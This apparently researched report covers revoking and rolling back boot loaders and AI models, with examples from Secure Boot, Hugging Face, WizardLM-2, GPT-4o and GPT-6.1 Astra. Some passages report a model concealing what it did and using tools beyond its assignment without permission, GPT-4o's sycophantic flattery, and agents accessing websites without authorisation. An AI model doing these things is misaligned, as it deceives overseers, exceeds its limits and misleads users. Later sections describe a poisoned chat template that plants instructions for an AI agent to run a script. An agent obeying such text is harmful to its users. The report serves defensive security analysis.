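The layered verifier's extra checks should work just as well for a language model, because a sequence number is equally short whether the manifest describes 4 MB or 400 GB. Computing the digests takes longer for larger files. The Pi's embedding model produces 1,024 four-byte numbers per passage, so the embeddings for 950 passages take up about 3.9 MB. Checking the pack took 4.4 milliseconds with its files already in memory. A model with 7 billion four-bit parameters takes up at least 3.5 GB, about 900 times as much, so checking it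 at the same speed would take about four seconds. Reading it from a memory card at 100 MB per second would take 35 seconds.

That is acceptable for an occasional update but inconvenient every time the model loads. Checking only at installation is faster but misses later changes, as in the Apple experiment. The researchers assume that the device runs exactly the bytes it verified, which is therefore harder to guarantee for a large model.

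Storage is another difficulty. A device that overwrites its only model with a bad download has nothing to run. Uptane recommends keeping the working version until the new one has passed its checks, which requires room for two copies, or for one copy and the differences between the versions.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, in their comparison of update types, list a return to an earlier version as the only way to revoke full model weights. This is their judgement, not a test result. The publisher would need to issue only a small new manifest, but a device that has already deleted the earlier weights would have to receive several gigabytes again.

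## Secure Boot: revoking software that was validly signed

Each time a modern PC starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks a signature before Windows or Linux loads. This keeps out bootkits, malicious programs that load before the operating system and can disable its defences. Most PCs accept programs that Microsoft has signed. Validly signed programs have repeatedly turned out to have serious flaws, and fixing such a program can be much easier than revoking its old copies.

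### How a PC checks a boot loader

A PC's firmware, the software built into its main circuit board, runs first. It loads a boot loader, a small program on the disk that starts the operating system. As the security company ESET explains, the firmware compares the boot loader with two lists. One, db, contains the certificates and digests that the firmware trusts. The other, dbx, contains those it must refuse. If *L* is the boot loader, *H*(*L*) its digest and *c* the certificate behind its signature, the firmware runs *L* when

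*c* or *H*(*L*) is in db, and neither is in dbx.

PC makers usually put Microsoft's certificates in db at the factory. So that a Linux distribution can boot on these PCs, Microsoft signs a small program named shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. Shim uses that certificate to check the next boot loader, usually GRUB, which then checks the core of the operating system. The distribution can therefore update GRUB without asking Microsoft for a new signature.

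In its original form, the check ignores versions and dates. Suppose Microsoft fixes a flaw in the Windows boot manager and a PC installs the update. The old boot manager still has a valid signature and its digest isn't in dbx, so an attacker with administrator rights can put the old file back and the firmware will run it. This works even if the PC never had the flawed program, because attackers can bring their own copy.

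Certificate expiry doesn't block old boot software either. Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot software expired on 27 June 2026, but firmware still accepts everything signed with it. An old boot loader therefore keeps working until somebody revokes it, unlike a file in The Update Framework, which stops working by itself after a few days or months.

### BootHole and BlackLotus

BootHole, disclosed in 2020, was a flaw in how GRUB read its configuration file. Many Linux distributions had signed their own builds of GRUB, so many files had to be blocked. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a copy of the specification for a newer revocation method, says the response added 3 certificates and 150 digests to dbx. It also says the response took each organisation involved months of work and that some upgrades are expected to take years. Eclypsium's *Boothole How it Started How Its Going* described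 the response as still under way in April 2021.

BlackLotus is a bootkit that exploits a flaw in the Windows boot manager. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2022, but by October somebody was selling BlackLotus on hacking forums for $5,000. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed in March that BlackLotus worked and that the vulnerable boot loaders were still missing from dbx. The seller had claimed that revoking them was impossible because the flaw affected hundreds of boot loaders still in use.

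The US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned that more vulnerable boot loaders existed than dbx could hold. It gave administrators eight digests they could block, but advised most administrators against doing so because attackers could quickly switch to another old boot loader. It also warned that the published fixes could give organisations a false sense of security.

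### A deny list or a minimum number

PCs typically reserve 32 kB for dbx, Secure Boot's revocation list. The BootHole update used about 10 kB, and together with earlier revocations it could bring the total to almost 15 kB. According to an estimate in a comment in *sbat.h*, a source file of the network boot program iPXE, dbx has room for fewer than ten revocations of this size in total. The blogger mjg59 points out that GRUB, which includes several image parsers and a font parser, keeps needing new ones.

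The alternative for Linux is Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot program includes its name and a generation number, and the signature covers both. Developers raise the number only when they fix a security flaw. The PC stores a short list of the lowest acceptable numbers. Shim checks its own number against this list, then checks the number of each program before loading it, and refuses to run anything whose number is too low.

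Suppose ten distributions have each signed 15 builds of GRUB with the same flaw. Each build's digest takes 32 bytes in dbx, plus 16 bytes to identify who added it. A year later, somebody finds another flaw, and by then each distribution has signed five more builds that contain it.

| | Deny list (dbx) | Minimum generation (SBAT) |
|---|---|---|
| First flaw | 150 entries, 7,200 bytes | `grub,1` becomes `grub,2` |
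| Second flaw | 50 more entries, 2,400 bytes | `grub,2` becomes `grub,3` |
| Total | 200 entries, 9,600 bytes | 1 entry, 7 bytes |

The deny list grows with every flawed file, but the SBAT list grows only when it must cover another component or an exception. One sample SBAT list in the specification takes up 35 bytes and includes entries for shim and GRUB and a special rule for Fedora's GRUB.

If one distribution gets its GRUB fix wrong, it can release a corrected build with a higher distribution-specific number. The SBAT list can then require that number from that distribution alone, so the others don't have to release anything. That requirement becomes unnecessary the next time the general GRUB number goes up. *SBAT example*, a presentation slide, shows a Debian build of GRUB 2.14 with both its general and its Debian-specific numbers at 5.

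A minimum generation number works well when every old version is bad and every new one is good. It can't exclude a version while still allowing the ones before it. In the earlier example of three models, the developer withdrew version 3 and returned to version 2. A deny list can block version 3 with one digest. With a minimum, the developer would have to sign version 2 again with a generation number higher than version 3's, then raise the minimum to that number.

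SBAT works only if the checking program supports it. Shim has supported it only since version 15.3, so an attacker can use an older shim that doesn't check the list. On 16 February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims, all signed by Microsoft and at version 0.9 or below, that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft added their digests to dbx on 9 June, three weeks later than first planned. SBAT therefore reduces the need for a deny list but doesn't remove it. According to ESET, nobody can reliably say how many more old shims exist, because the public record of shim reviews began only in 2017.

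### Microsoft's change of method

Microsoft first tried to stop BlackLotus with a rule that blocked vulnerable boot managers by version number, and added those the rule didn't cover to dbx. Ogbuanya (2024), writing for Microsoft in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, explained that Microsoft had since found several ways around the rule. The company decided instead to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all Windows boot managers.

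Revoking the certificate with one dbx entry would block every old Windows boot manager, including the good ones. The SBAT specification had dismissed this kind of revocation as impractical because it would disable too much working software. But Microsoft was already replacing the certificate, which was due to expire in 2026, so it could sign the current boot manager with a new certificate before revoking the old one.

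Microsoft also added a version check to guard against future flaws. The newer boot manager compares its own security version number with one stored in the firmware, and doesn't run if its own is lower. Older boot managers don't make this comparison, so the protection also depends on revoking the 2011 certificate.

### Why revocation takes years

A PC with the new dbx entry will not run the old boot manager from any source, including the recovery drives, USB installation media and network boot servers that Ogbuanya lists. An administrator may not discover that a recovery drive has stopped working until they need it.

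Revocation is particularly difficult when PCs boot from a network server. PCs that don't yet trust the new certificate can't start from the server once it switches to the new boot manager, and PCs that have applied the revocation can't start from it until it does. The administrator therefore has to make sure every PC trusts the new certificate before changing the server.

Some firmware also fails to update its lists correctly. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company was still revising in June 2026, describes problems with certain HP computers, Qualcomm chips and disk-encryption software. Some VMware virtual machines don't start after the change. In its guidance for large organisations, Microsoft acknowledges that it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, and asks customers to test at least one device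 of each type.

Revoking software by minimum generation number makes the list smaller and easier to store, but it still blocks software that people use. Burmashev (2024) mentions in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that some vendors' updates that year stopped computers with two operating systems from starting properly.

Vendors have reason to be cautious about revoking software, because if a revocation stops a PC from starting, its owner notices immediately and blames the update. Delaying a revocation harms only the victims of an attack, who may never find out why they were vulnerable.

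### The rollout in 2026

Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) announced that the first protections would be off by default. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft's Secure Boot BlackLotus Patching To Extend into 2024* (2023) reported a plan to enforce them on all Windows devices in the first quarter of 2024. Microsoft's *Latest Windows hardening guidance and key dates* (2023) lists two later targets, "October 2024 or later" and "January 2026 or later".

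In June 2026 Microsoft still listed the date as "to be announced", with at least six months' notice. Until then, administrators have to apply the revocation themselves. The order matters, because a PC that revokes the old certificate before it trusts the new one won't start:

1. Add the 2023 certificate to db and install a boot manager signed with it. Microsoft's monthly updates may already have done this on PCs that the company considers safe to change.
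2. Update recovery drives, installation media and network servers.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx.
4. Store the new minimum security version number in the firmware.

Attackers have taken advantage of the delay. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes a bootkit similar to BlackLotus that exploits the same 2022 flaw. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), attackers used it in early 2026 against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to China. BlackX works even on PCs with Microsoft's fix if nobody has done the manual steps. The 2011 Windows certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but the researchers confirmed that the old boot managers still load unless the certificate is in dbx.

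Revocation would have made it harder for these attackers to stay hidden on the PCs, but it would not have kept them out of the network, because they already had administrator rights.

The certificate that Microsoft used to sign changes to db and dbx also expired in June 2026. A PC whose firmware lacks the 2023 replacement can't verify changes signed with the new key, so it could miss later revocations.

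### AWS Signer's shorter list

Amazon's code-signing service makes revocation much simpler, because its customers' software can consult a revocation service when it deploys a program. A customer can permanently revoke one signature without revoking the key. A container image with a revoked signature fails validation the next time somebody tries to deploy it. A package for Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, fails its signature checks in every AWS region of the same group. AWS recommends revocation only for critical cases, such as a leaked secret key.

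AWS has to support revocation checks for a signature only until six months after it expires. After that, the signature fails because it is too old. Secure Boot ignores expiry, so a digest has to stay in dbx for as long as PCs trust the certificate behind it. The AWS approach, however, requires publishers to re-sign any software they want to keep in use.

The container check happens at deployment, so it doesn't by itself stop a container that is already running. Similarly, a new dbx entry in Secure Boot takes effect only when the PC next starts.

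### What carries over to models

The storage limit on Secure Boot's revocation list doesn't apply to AI models. A million 32-byte digests take up 32 MB, which is tiny compared with the weights of a large language model, so a model publisher could list every bad file.

Finding all those files would be difficult for models too. BootHole required 150 digests because many organisations had built their own versions of GRUB. People also publish compressed and fine-tuned versions of the same model, each with a different digest, and these may inherit the original's flaw. Under SBAT, distributions keep GRUB's general generation number in their own builds, so raising the minimum once can block them all. Publishers of derived models could likewise include the original model's number in their signed manifests. However, anyone can publish a derived model without that number, whereas Microsoft can refuse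 to sign a shim that doesn't follow the rules.

An organisation that runs only a few models could avoid this problem with a list of approved models, like the one described earlier. The NSA tested such custom lists for Secure Boot and found that they stopped threats like BootHole and BlackLotus before anyone had discovered the flaws. But it considered them too much work for most organisations, which have many kinds of PC and frequent software updates. A list of five approved models would be much easier to maintain.

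Revoking a model in use would also cause problems like those caused by revoking a boot loader. Many operators keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. If the developer revokes that version, these operators lose their equivalent of a recovery drive and may not notice until they need it.

Enforcement is the hardest part of Secure Boot to copy for AI models. An attacker with administrator rights can replace the boot loader on the disk, but the firmware rejects any change to dbx that isn't signed with an authorised key. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove dbx entries either. On an ordinary server, an administrator can edit the software that checks a model, or load the model without it. Comparable protection would require the firmware to check the operating system, the operating system to check the model-loading software, and that software to check the model against a current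 list in protected storage.

Even this protection has limits when the owner wants the old version. Microsoft instructs people whose PCs won't start to turn off Secure Boot and reset its lists to the factory settings, which removes the newer revocations.

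## Hugging Face: changing versions, deleted models and surviving copies

Hugging Face can stop supplying a model, but it can't block the use of copies people have already downloaded. A PC's firmware, by contrast, can refuse a revoked boot loader that is already on the disk. The hub hosts more than three million public models, and publishers can change or delete theirs at any time. The files a user gets under a given name therefore depend on the date and on what their computer has kept from earlier downloads.

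### From a model's name to its files

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder with a record of every saved change. Each saved change, or commit, has a 40-character identifier that is a digest of the files and their history. The repository's name combines an author and a model, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`, an invented example from Unit 42, security company Palo Alto Networks' research team.

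According to Hugging Face, a user who gives only this name gets the latest version on `main`, the default branch. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever the publisher changes something. Users can instead ask for a tag such as `v1.0`, which publishers normally leave on one commit but can move. They can also ask for a commit identifier, which always refers to the same version.

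Popular programs for running models, such as Transformers and vLLM, fetch files with a Python library named `huggingface_hub`. When a program asks this client for a file from `main`, the client takes these steps:

1. It asks the hub about the file. The reply gives the current commit's identifier and the file's digest and size.
2. It writes the commit identifier into a small file named `main` in its cache, a folder on the user's computer.
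3. It looks in the cache for that commit's copy of the file and uses it if it's there.
4. Otherwise it downloads the file and adds it to the cache.

Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* shows a small language model with two cached versions that differ only in the README. The cache holds two READMEs but a single 321 MB weights file, so a new commit doesn't always mean new weights. When the weights do change, the client also keeps the earlier ones, and a program can still load them by specifying the earlier commit.

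### How an old version could get in

In step 2 the client overwrites the stored commit identifier without checking which commit is newer. It can't tell from the identifiers, because they are digests and have no order, and the cache contains no version numbers or expiry dates. Suppose a user has version 2 of the model from the earlier example, in which version 1 has a known safety flaw, and an attacker can answer requests in the hub's place. The attacker replies that `main` points to version 1's commit, and the client accepts this. If version 1 is still in the cache from January, the attacker doesn't have to send the weights.

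The encrypted connection to Hugging Face makes this difficult for someone on the network, but a mirror operator could do it easily. The `HF_ENDPOINT` setting sends the client to a different address. Hugging Face suggests it for organisations with a private hub, but the address can belong to any server that responds as Hugging Face's does. If a mirror stopped copying new files in January, users who request `main` will get January's models, even if the operator means no harm.

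Hiding an update is easier still, because the attacker only has to block the connection. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the client waits ten seconds by default for a response about the latest version and then uses its cached files. As long as the attacker keeps blocking the hub, a user of version 1 would get version 1 again after a ten-second wait each time the program starts. A client of The Update Framework would report an error once its metadata expired, but Hugging Face's client has no such limit.

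Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that an earlier version of the client stops with an error if an attacker presents a false certificate, but continues with the copy it has if the attacker drops the connection. In the latter case, it logs a warning about the missed update check when the user has chosen a download folder, but not when the file comes from the ordinary cache.

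Some users turn off the check for new versions by running the client in offline mode, where it never contacts the hub and models load faster. Hugging Face recommends this mode to people with slow connections who don't care about having the latest version. The advice is reasonable for routine improvements, but users in offline mode will also miss safety fixes.

### What pinning prevents, and what it costs

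Unit 42 recommends pinning, which in Python means adding the commit identifier to the request:

`from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1", revision="abcdef1234567890")`

The publisher can then move `main`, and so can a thief with the publisher's password, without changing the files this program loads.

Pinning works only if the server is honest or the client checks what the server sends. The client could recompute the digests behind a commit identifier, but the earlier version of its code doesn't. It takes the file's digest from the server's reply, and for an ordinary download it passes only the expected size to the function that fetches the file. A dishonest mirror could therefore send different files when the client requests the pinned commit. Companies that download through a mirror should also verify a signature or compare the file's digest with one from another source.

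A user who pins a version also misses fixes and withdrawals. Once that version is cached, the client loads it without contacting the hub.

Anyone who pins a commit therefore has to check for news of the model separately. A script could compare the pinned commit with `main` once a week, but it would flag even a corrected spelling mistake in a README. It also wouldn't show the reason for a change. If the developer withdrew version 3 and put version 2's files back on `main`, the script would report a new commit, as it would for an ordinary release.

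### Deleted, disabled and nonexistent models

Hugging Face's *Utilities* shows that the hub returns error 401 with the message "Repository Not Found" when a program requests a repository that has never existed. People without access to a private repository get the same error. Unit 42 reports that the hub returns error 404 for models whose author has deleted their account. A comment in Hugging Face's client code calls the 401 code misleading. The client reports all these cases as a repository it couldn't find, so neither the program nor its user can tell a deleted model from a misspelt name.

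The hub returns a different message for a disabled repository, "Access to this resource is disabled." A new user can conclude that the model existed and that somebody blocked it. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors* describes this error as meaning that the author disabled the repository, but Hugging Face also disables repositories that break its rules, so the user can't tell from the message whether the developer withdrew the model or Hugging Face removed it as malware.

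Users who already have the files may not see an error when a repository is missing or disabled. If the hub can't find a repository, the client looks for a cached copy before raising an error, because the cause might be an expired password or a fault at the hub. The client handles a disabled repository the same way because that error belongs to the same general class. If the repository still exists but a file or branch is missing, the client raises an error immediately.

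The table shows the results when a program requests one file.

| Event at the hub | No copy, asks for `main` | Cached copy, asks for `main` | Cached copy, asks for its commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher releases a new version | New version | New version | Old version |
| Publisher removes the file from `main` | Error | Error | Old version |
| Publisher deletes the repository | "Not found" error | Old version | Old version |
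| Hugging Face disables the repository | "Disabled" error | Old version | Old version |
| Attacker blocks the connection | Error | Old version | Old version |

A publisher who wants existing users to notice a withdrawal would therefore do better to remove the weights from `main` and keep the repository. Programs that request `main` would then fail, even on computers with a cached copy, and the README could explain why. If the publisher deleted the whole repository instead, programs with a cached copy would keep running the withdrawn model.

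A deliberate failure can also take down a service, a risk the Notary Project warned about for containers. It does not help users who have pinned a version or work offline.

### When somebody else takes the name

Unit 42 found that when a Hugging Face account was deleted, its name became available again, so anybody could register it and upload a model under the old name. Programs that request the model by name would then fetch the replacement instead of getting an error.

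Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry detects cavities in dental images. The company deletes its account, and programs that depend on toothfAIry stop working. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious toothfAIry, and the programs start working again.

The change is harder to notice if DentalAI first transfers the model to a company that has bought it. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the client follows the redirect automatically. Nothing fails, so nobody has a reason to update the name in their code. If DentalAI later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

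Unit 42 expects users to experience downtime after a deletion, which might alert them. But if a computer has a cached copy of the model, the client can fall back to it and avoid downtime while the name is unregistered. Once the attacker registers the name, the hub reports a new commit on `main`, and the client downloads it like any other update.

Unit 42 tested the attack on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose a model from Hugging Face and run it on Google's servers, and marks the models Google has verified as deployable. Several of these models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to an attacker and accepts commands. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container it ran in,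 which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers got the permissions of the customer's endpoint and, through them, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests. Kaggle also listed several models with reusable names.

Unit 42 searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some very popular, that referred to models with reusable names. The names also appeared in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, where developers might not think to look. Unit 42 doesn't say what share of these projects pinned a commit, so it is unclear how many would have fetched a replacement.

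After receiving the report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. It marks these models as "verification unsuccessful" and blocks customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no comparable fix by either. It warned that organisations which fetch models by name alone remained at risk. Google's scan protects Vertex AI customers but not people who download models directly from Hugging Face. It could also miss a name that an attacker re-registers between scans, because the account would exist again by the next scan.

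Pinning prevents this attack. If a new DentalAI repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, a computer without a cached copy gets an error. The attacker could upload a saved copy of the original repository, including its commits, but pinned users would then get the original files.

A signature check would also catch a malicious replacement, since the attacker doesn't have DentalAI's key, but it would accept an old version of toothfAIry that DentalAI had signed. Unit 42 didn't test such a replay. It would be of little use to an attacker who wants to run their own code, but it could bring back a known weakness in the model.

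### Five malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Malspark, an open-source security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models that had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. Düzgün explains that the "victims" in the title are downloads. One person may download a model several times, and many downloaders may never have triggered the attack.

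All five were GGUF files. The GGUF format, which is popular for running models on personal computers, stores the weights and the chat template in one file. The scan looked mainly for poisoned templates and hidden data in such files, so five isn't the total number of harmful models on the hub.

An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of them, which had 1,946 downloads in total. A Windows program that can steal passwords and control the computer was hidden after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp never read that part of the file, so loading the model was harmless. The attack also needed a chat template that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of commands. If the user copied that line into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, the commands extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

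Mir2k uploaded the two files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and added malicious templates on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says that earlier downloads contain the program but not the trigger. A user who had pinned the first version would have kept the harmless template, while one who followed `main` would have received the malicious one as an update. Waiting two days before accepting a new version would probably have helped too, because Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by 28 November.

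The other three models came from an account named timdedid and were identical. Whenever the user's last message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work without the user copying anything if the agent had permission to run commands and the model obeyed. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

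Neither the two campaigns nor Unit 42's tests were rollback or freeze attacks. Mir2k's attack was the reverse of a rollback, because the newer version was the dangerous one. Signatures would not have helped much, because the attackers published the models themselves and could have signed every version with their own keys. Only the events after the discovery bear on freshness.

### Removal from one hub

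Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. The download counts had kept rising until then, and the total on 28 November was 2,807, which was 379 more than in Malspark's report.

Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered a copy of timdedid's model after all five repositories were disabled on Hugging Face. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, confirmed both facts on 29 November. The copy's page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick requested only the manifest and found that the model file's digest matched the one Malspark had published.

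The match shows that two hubs could share a list of malicious files by digest, without agreeing on names or accounts. Hugging Face's decision had no effect on Ollama, because each hub removes models separately. A shared list would identify only exact copies, so an attacker could evade it by changing one byte after the weights.

### Reaching people who already have a copy

As the table shows, a program with a cached copy of one of the five models may not display the hub's error. Someone who downloaded a malicious model on 26 November could have run it a week later without any sign that the hub had removed it.

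Hugging Face's current client code lets the hub include a warning in the header of any reply, which the client prints once per topic. Hugging Face could use this to tell users that a model is unsafe without making their programs fail. However, nothing in the code links these warnings to withdrawn models. The warnings also reach only users whose software contacts the hub and prints them, so someone who works offline or has pinned a version already in the cache won't see them.

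Hugging Face might also be able to contact some of the people who downloaded a model directly. By default, the client sends a logged-in user's access token with every request, so the hub could in principle identify which accounts downloaded a file. But users can download public models without an account, and Hugging Face can't reach anyone who got the model from a colleague or from Ollama.

People who had the files therefore depended on news reports and had to search for themselves. KIberblick advised them to search servers, caches and internal registries, and to use Malspark's published digests to find renamed files. Hugging Face's cache makes part of this easy because it names each large file by its SHA-256 digest, so an administrator can find a known bad model by searching file names, without reading gigabytes of weights. On Windows computers that don't allow symbolic links, the cache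 keeps the original names, so the administrator has to compute the digests. Mir2k's hidden program runs only on Windows, so this could apply to many of the computers at risk.

KIberblick also recommends that teams record the commit and digest of each model they check, distribute that exact file internally, and check every new version. A team that had approved Mir2k's first version would have avoided the malicious template but would still have the hidden program on its computers. Like a user with a flawed model from an honest developer, the team would then need to be told promptly that the approved digest is no longer acceptable.

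### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) refers to NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face and links to NVIDIA's announcement that it would acquire the company. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue, so it has the software and experience to offer signing on a much larger hub.

Signing would help most with reused names. But if NVIDIA used its current procedure on Hugging Face, a cached copy of a withdrawn model would still pass verification, and so would an old version from an outdated mirror.

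## WizardLM-2 and OpenAI's models: withdrawing released and hosted models

Hugging Face disabled the five malicious models because they broke its rules. Developers also withdraw their own models, and whether they succeed depends largely on who has the files. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours, but other people had already copied it. A year later OpenAI took about four days to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o, which ran only on servers OpenAI controlled. In September 2026 headlines said that OpenAI had pulled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had never released it.

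### WizardLM-2's few hours online

A China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia built WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, dated the announcement to Monday, 15 April, but a report by The Information, quoted on the news site Slashdot, put the release on Tuesday. The time difference between China and the United States may explain the discrepancy.

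According to The Information, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM team published without this step. In an apology posted on X on 16 April and reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing.

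The team removed the model from GitHub and Hugging Face, and its blog post also disappeared. Links to the model then led to "404" error pages. The explanation was on X, so anyone who followed an old link, and any program that tried to download the files, got an error without a reason.

Several people had downloaded the model before the team deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. They uploaded copies to the same two services, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

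The team said in its apology that it was quickly completing the missing test. According to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, it also promised to release the model again afterwards. It doesn't seem to have done so through its own account. Around the end of 2024, the team's Hugging Face page listed ten models. The most recent update to any of them was on 19 January, three months before WizardLM-2 came out, so WizardLM-2 can't have been on the list. Microsoft could still have published it under another account.

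Readers of the apology learned that nobody at Microsoft had completed the required test, but not whether WizardLM-2 was any more harmful than the open models they already used.

### A host that kept the model

OctoAI started offering WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it appeared. Microsoft withdrew the model soon afterwards. OctoAI knew about the withdrawal but kept the model available. It also ran its own toxicity test and published the results.

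OctoAI knew what to check only because the team named the missing test in its apology. However, a host that profits from offering a model is not the ideal judge of whether to keep it, and its test may not have matched the one Microsoft's board required.

OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as an experimental model named `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned`, because it planned to change the model behind that name whenever a better variant of Mixtral appeared. A customer who read that Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 could easily have missed that their own program was using it. If OctoAI later substituted another model, the program would have switched to it without any change to the code.

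### What a signature on the copies would have told users

OMS, the signing format NVIDIA uses, had its first stable release a year after these events. But suppose the team had signed WizardLM-2 with a similar tool on the day the model came out.

A user who found an exact copy under a stranger's account could have verified that the files came from the WizardLM team and that the stranger had not altered them. This would have been useful because anyone could have uploaded a file with that name and hidden malware in it, as Mir2k later did with other models. But compressed and malicious copies would both have failed the check, so the user couldn't have told them apart.

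Users could not have learned from the signature that the team had skipped a test or deleted the original. The signature might even have helped the withdrawn model spread, because users would not have needed to trust the people who re-uploaded it.

The signature would not have helped OctoAI's customers. They sent questions to OctoAI's servers and received answers, so they had no model files to check.

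Signing could have been more useful before the release. If Microsoft's upload software had required a signed approval from the Deployment Safety Board listing the files' digests, the team would have discovered its mistake before anyone could copy the model. A signed approval could also have replaced the promised re-release. If WizardLM-2 had passed the test in May, the board could have signed an approval listing the original digests, and people with unaltered copies could have relied on it instead of downloading the model again.

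### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also says the updated model endorsed harmful statements.

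According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. This pushed the model towards flattery because people liked the flattering answers at first.

OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. By the next day it had returned all free users to an earlier version, and chief executive Sam Altman said paying users would follow later that day. So for part of 29 April, free and paying users of "GPT-4o" could get different versions.

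OpenAI chose the older version because it was safer, so this was not a rollback attack. ChatGPT's users didn't need a way to distinguish a legitimate rollback from an attack, because OpenAI made the change on its own servers. People who run downloaded models would need signed instructions that let their software make that distinction.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was "safer" only in relative terms. Analytics Insight mentions later reports, from around the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, that the model still tended to affirm users too strongly. OpenAI may have changed the model again in between, so these reports may not describe the restored version.

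The name GPT-4o did little to help users tell versions apart. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. Users who wanted to avoid the faulty version had to rely on OpenAI's announcements and the model's behaviour. Behaviour is weak evidence because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and OpenAI can change the hidden instructions it gives the model.

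In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users about the reversal and briefly explained the cause. Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer post of 2 May, which described how OpenAI builds and tests its updates, and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI could reverse the bad update quickly because it controlled the model centrally, but that control had also let it deliver the update to ChatGPT users without asking them to install anything. If GPT-4o had been a downloaded model, many users would probably still have been running the earlier version when the complaints began.

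### GPT-6.1 Astra was a cancelled release

News organisations described OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra differently. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, used the word "pulls", which suggests a product already on sale, although the article's summary mentioned expected delays to an upcoming launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay.

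CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, gives more detail from Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal. In internal testing, the model didn't follow instructions closely enough. It also tried to hide what it had or hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission.

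OpenAI's own researchers found the faults when they tested the model, and none of these accounts mentions customer access. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a cancelled release, and no user had a copy or a subscription that OpenAI could withdraw. The case shows the advantage of finding a fault before release, but not how well a developer can recall a model. Microsoft's required test could have caught any fault in WizardLM-2 before its release.

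A model can still affect outsiders while its developer is testing it. The July hack of Hugging Face happened during such testing, and in September OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, a week before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe during testing as well as in use, but did not say what would happen to GPT-6.1 Astra's weights.

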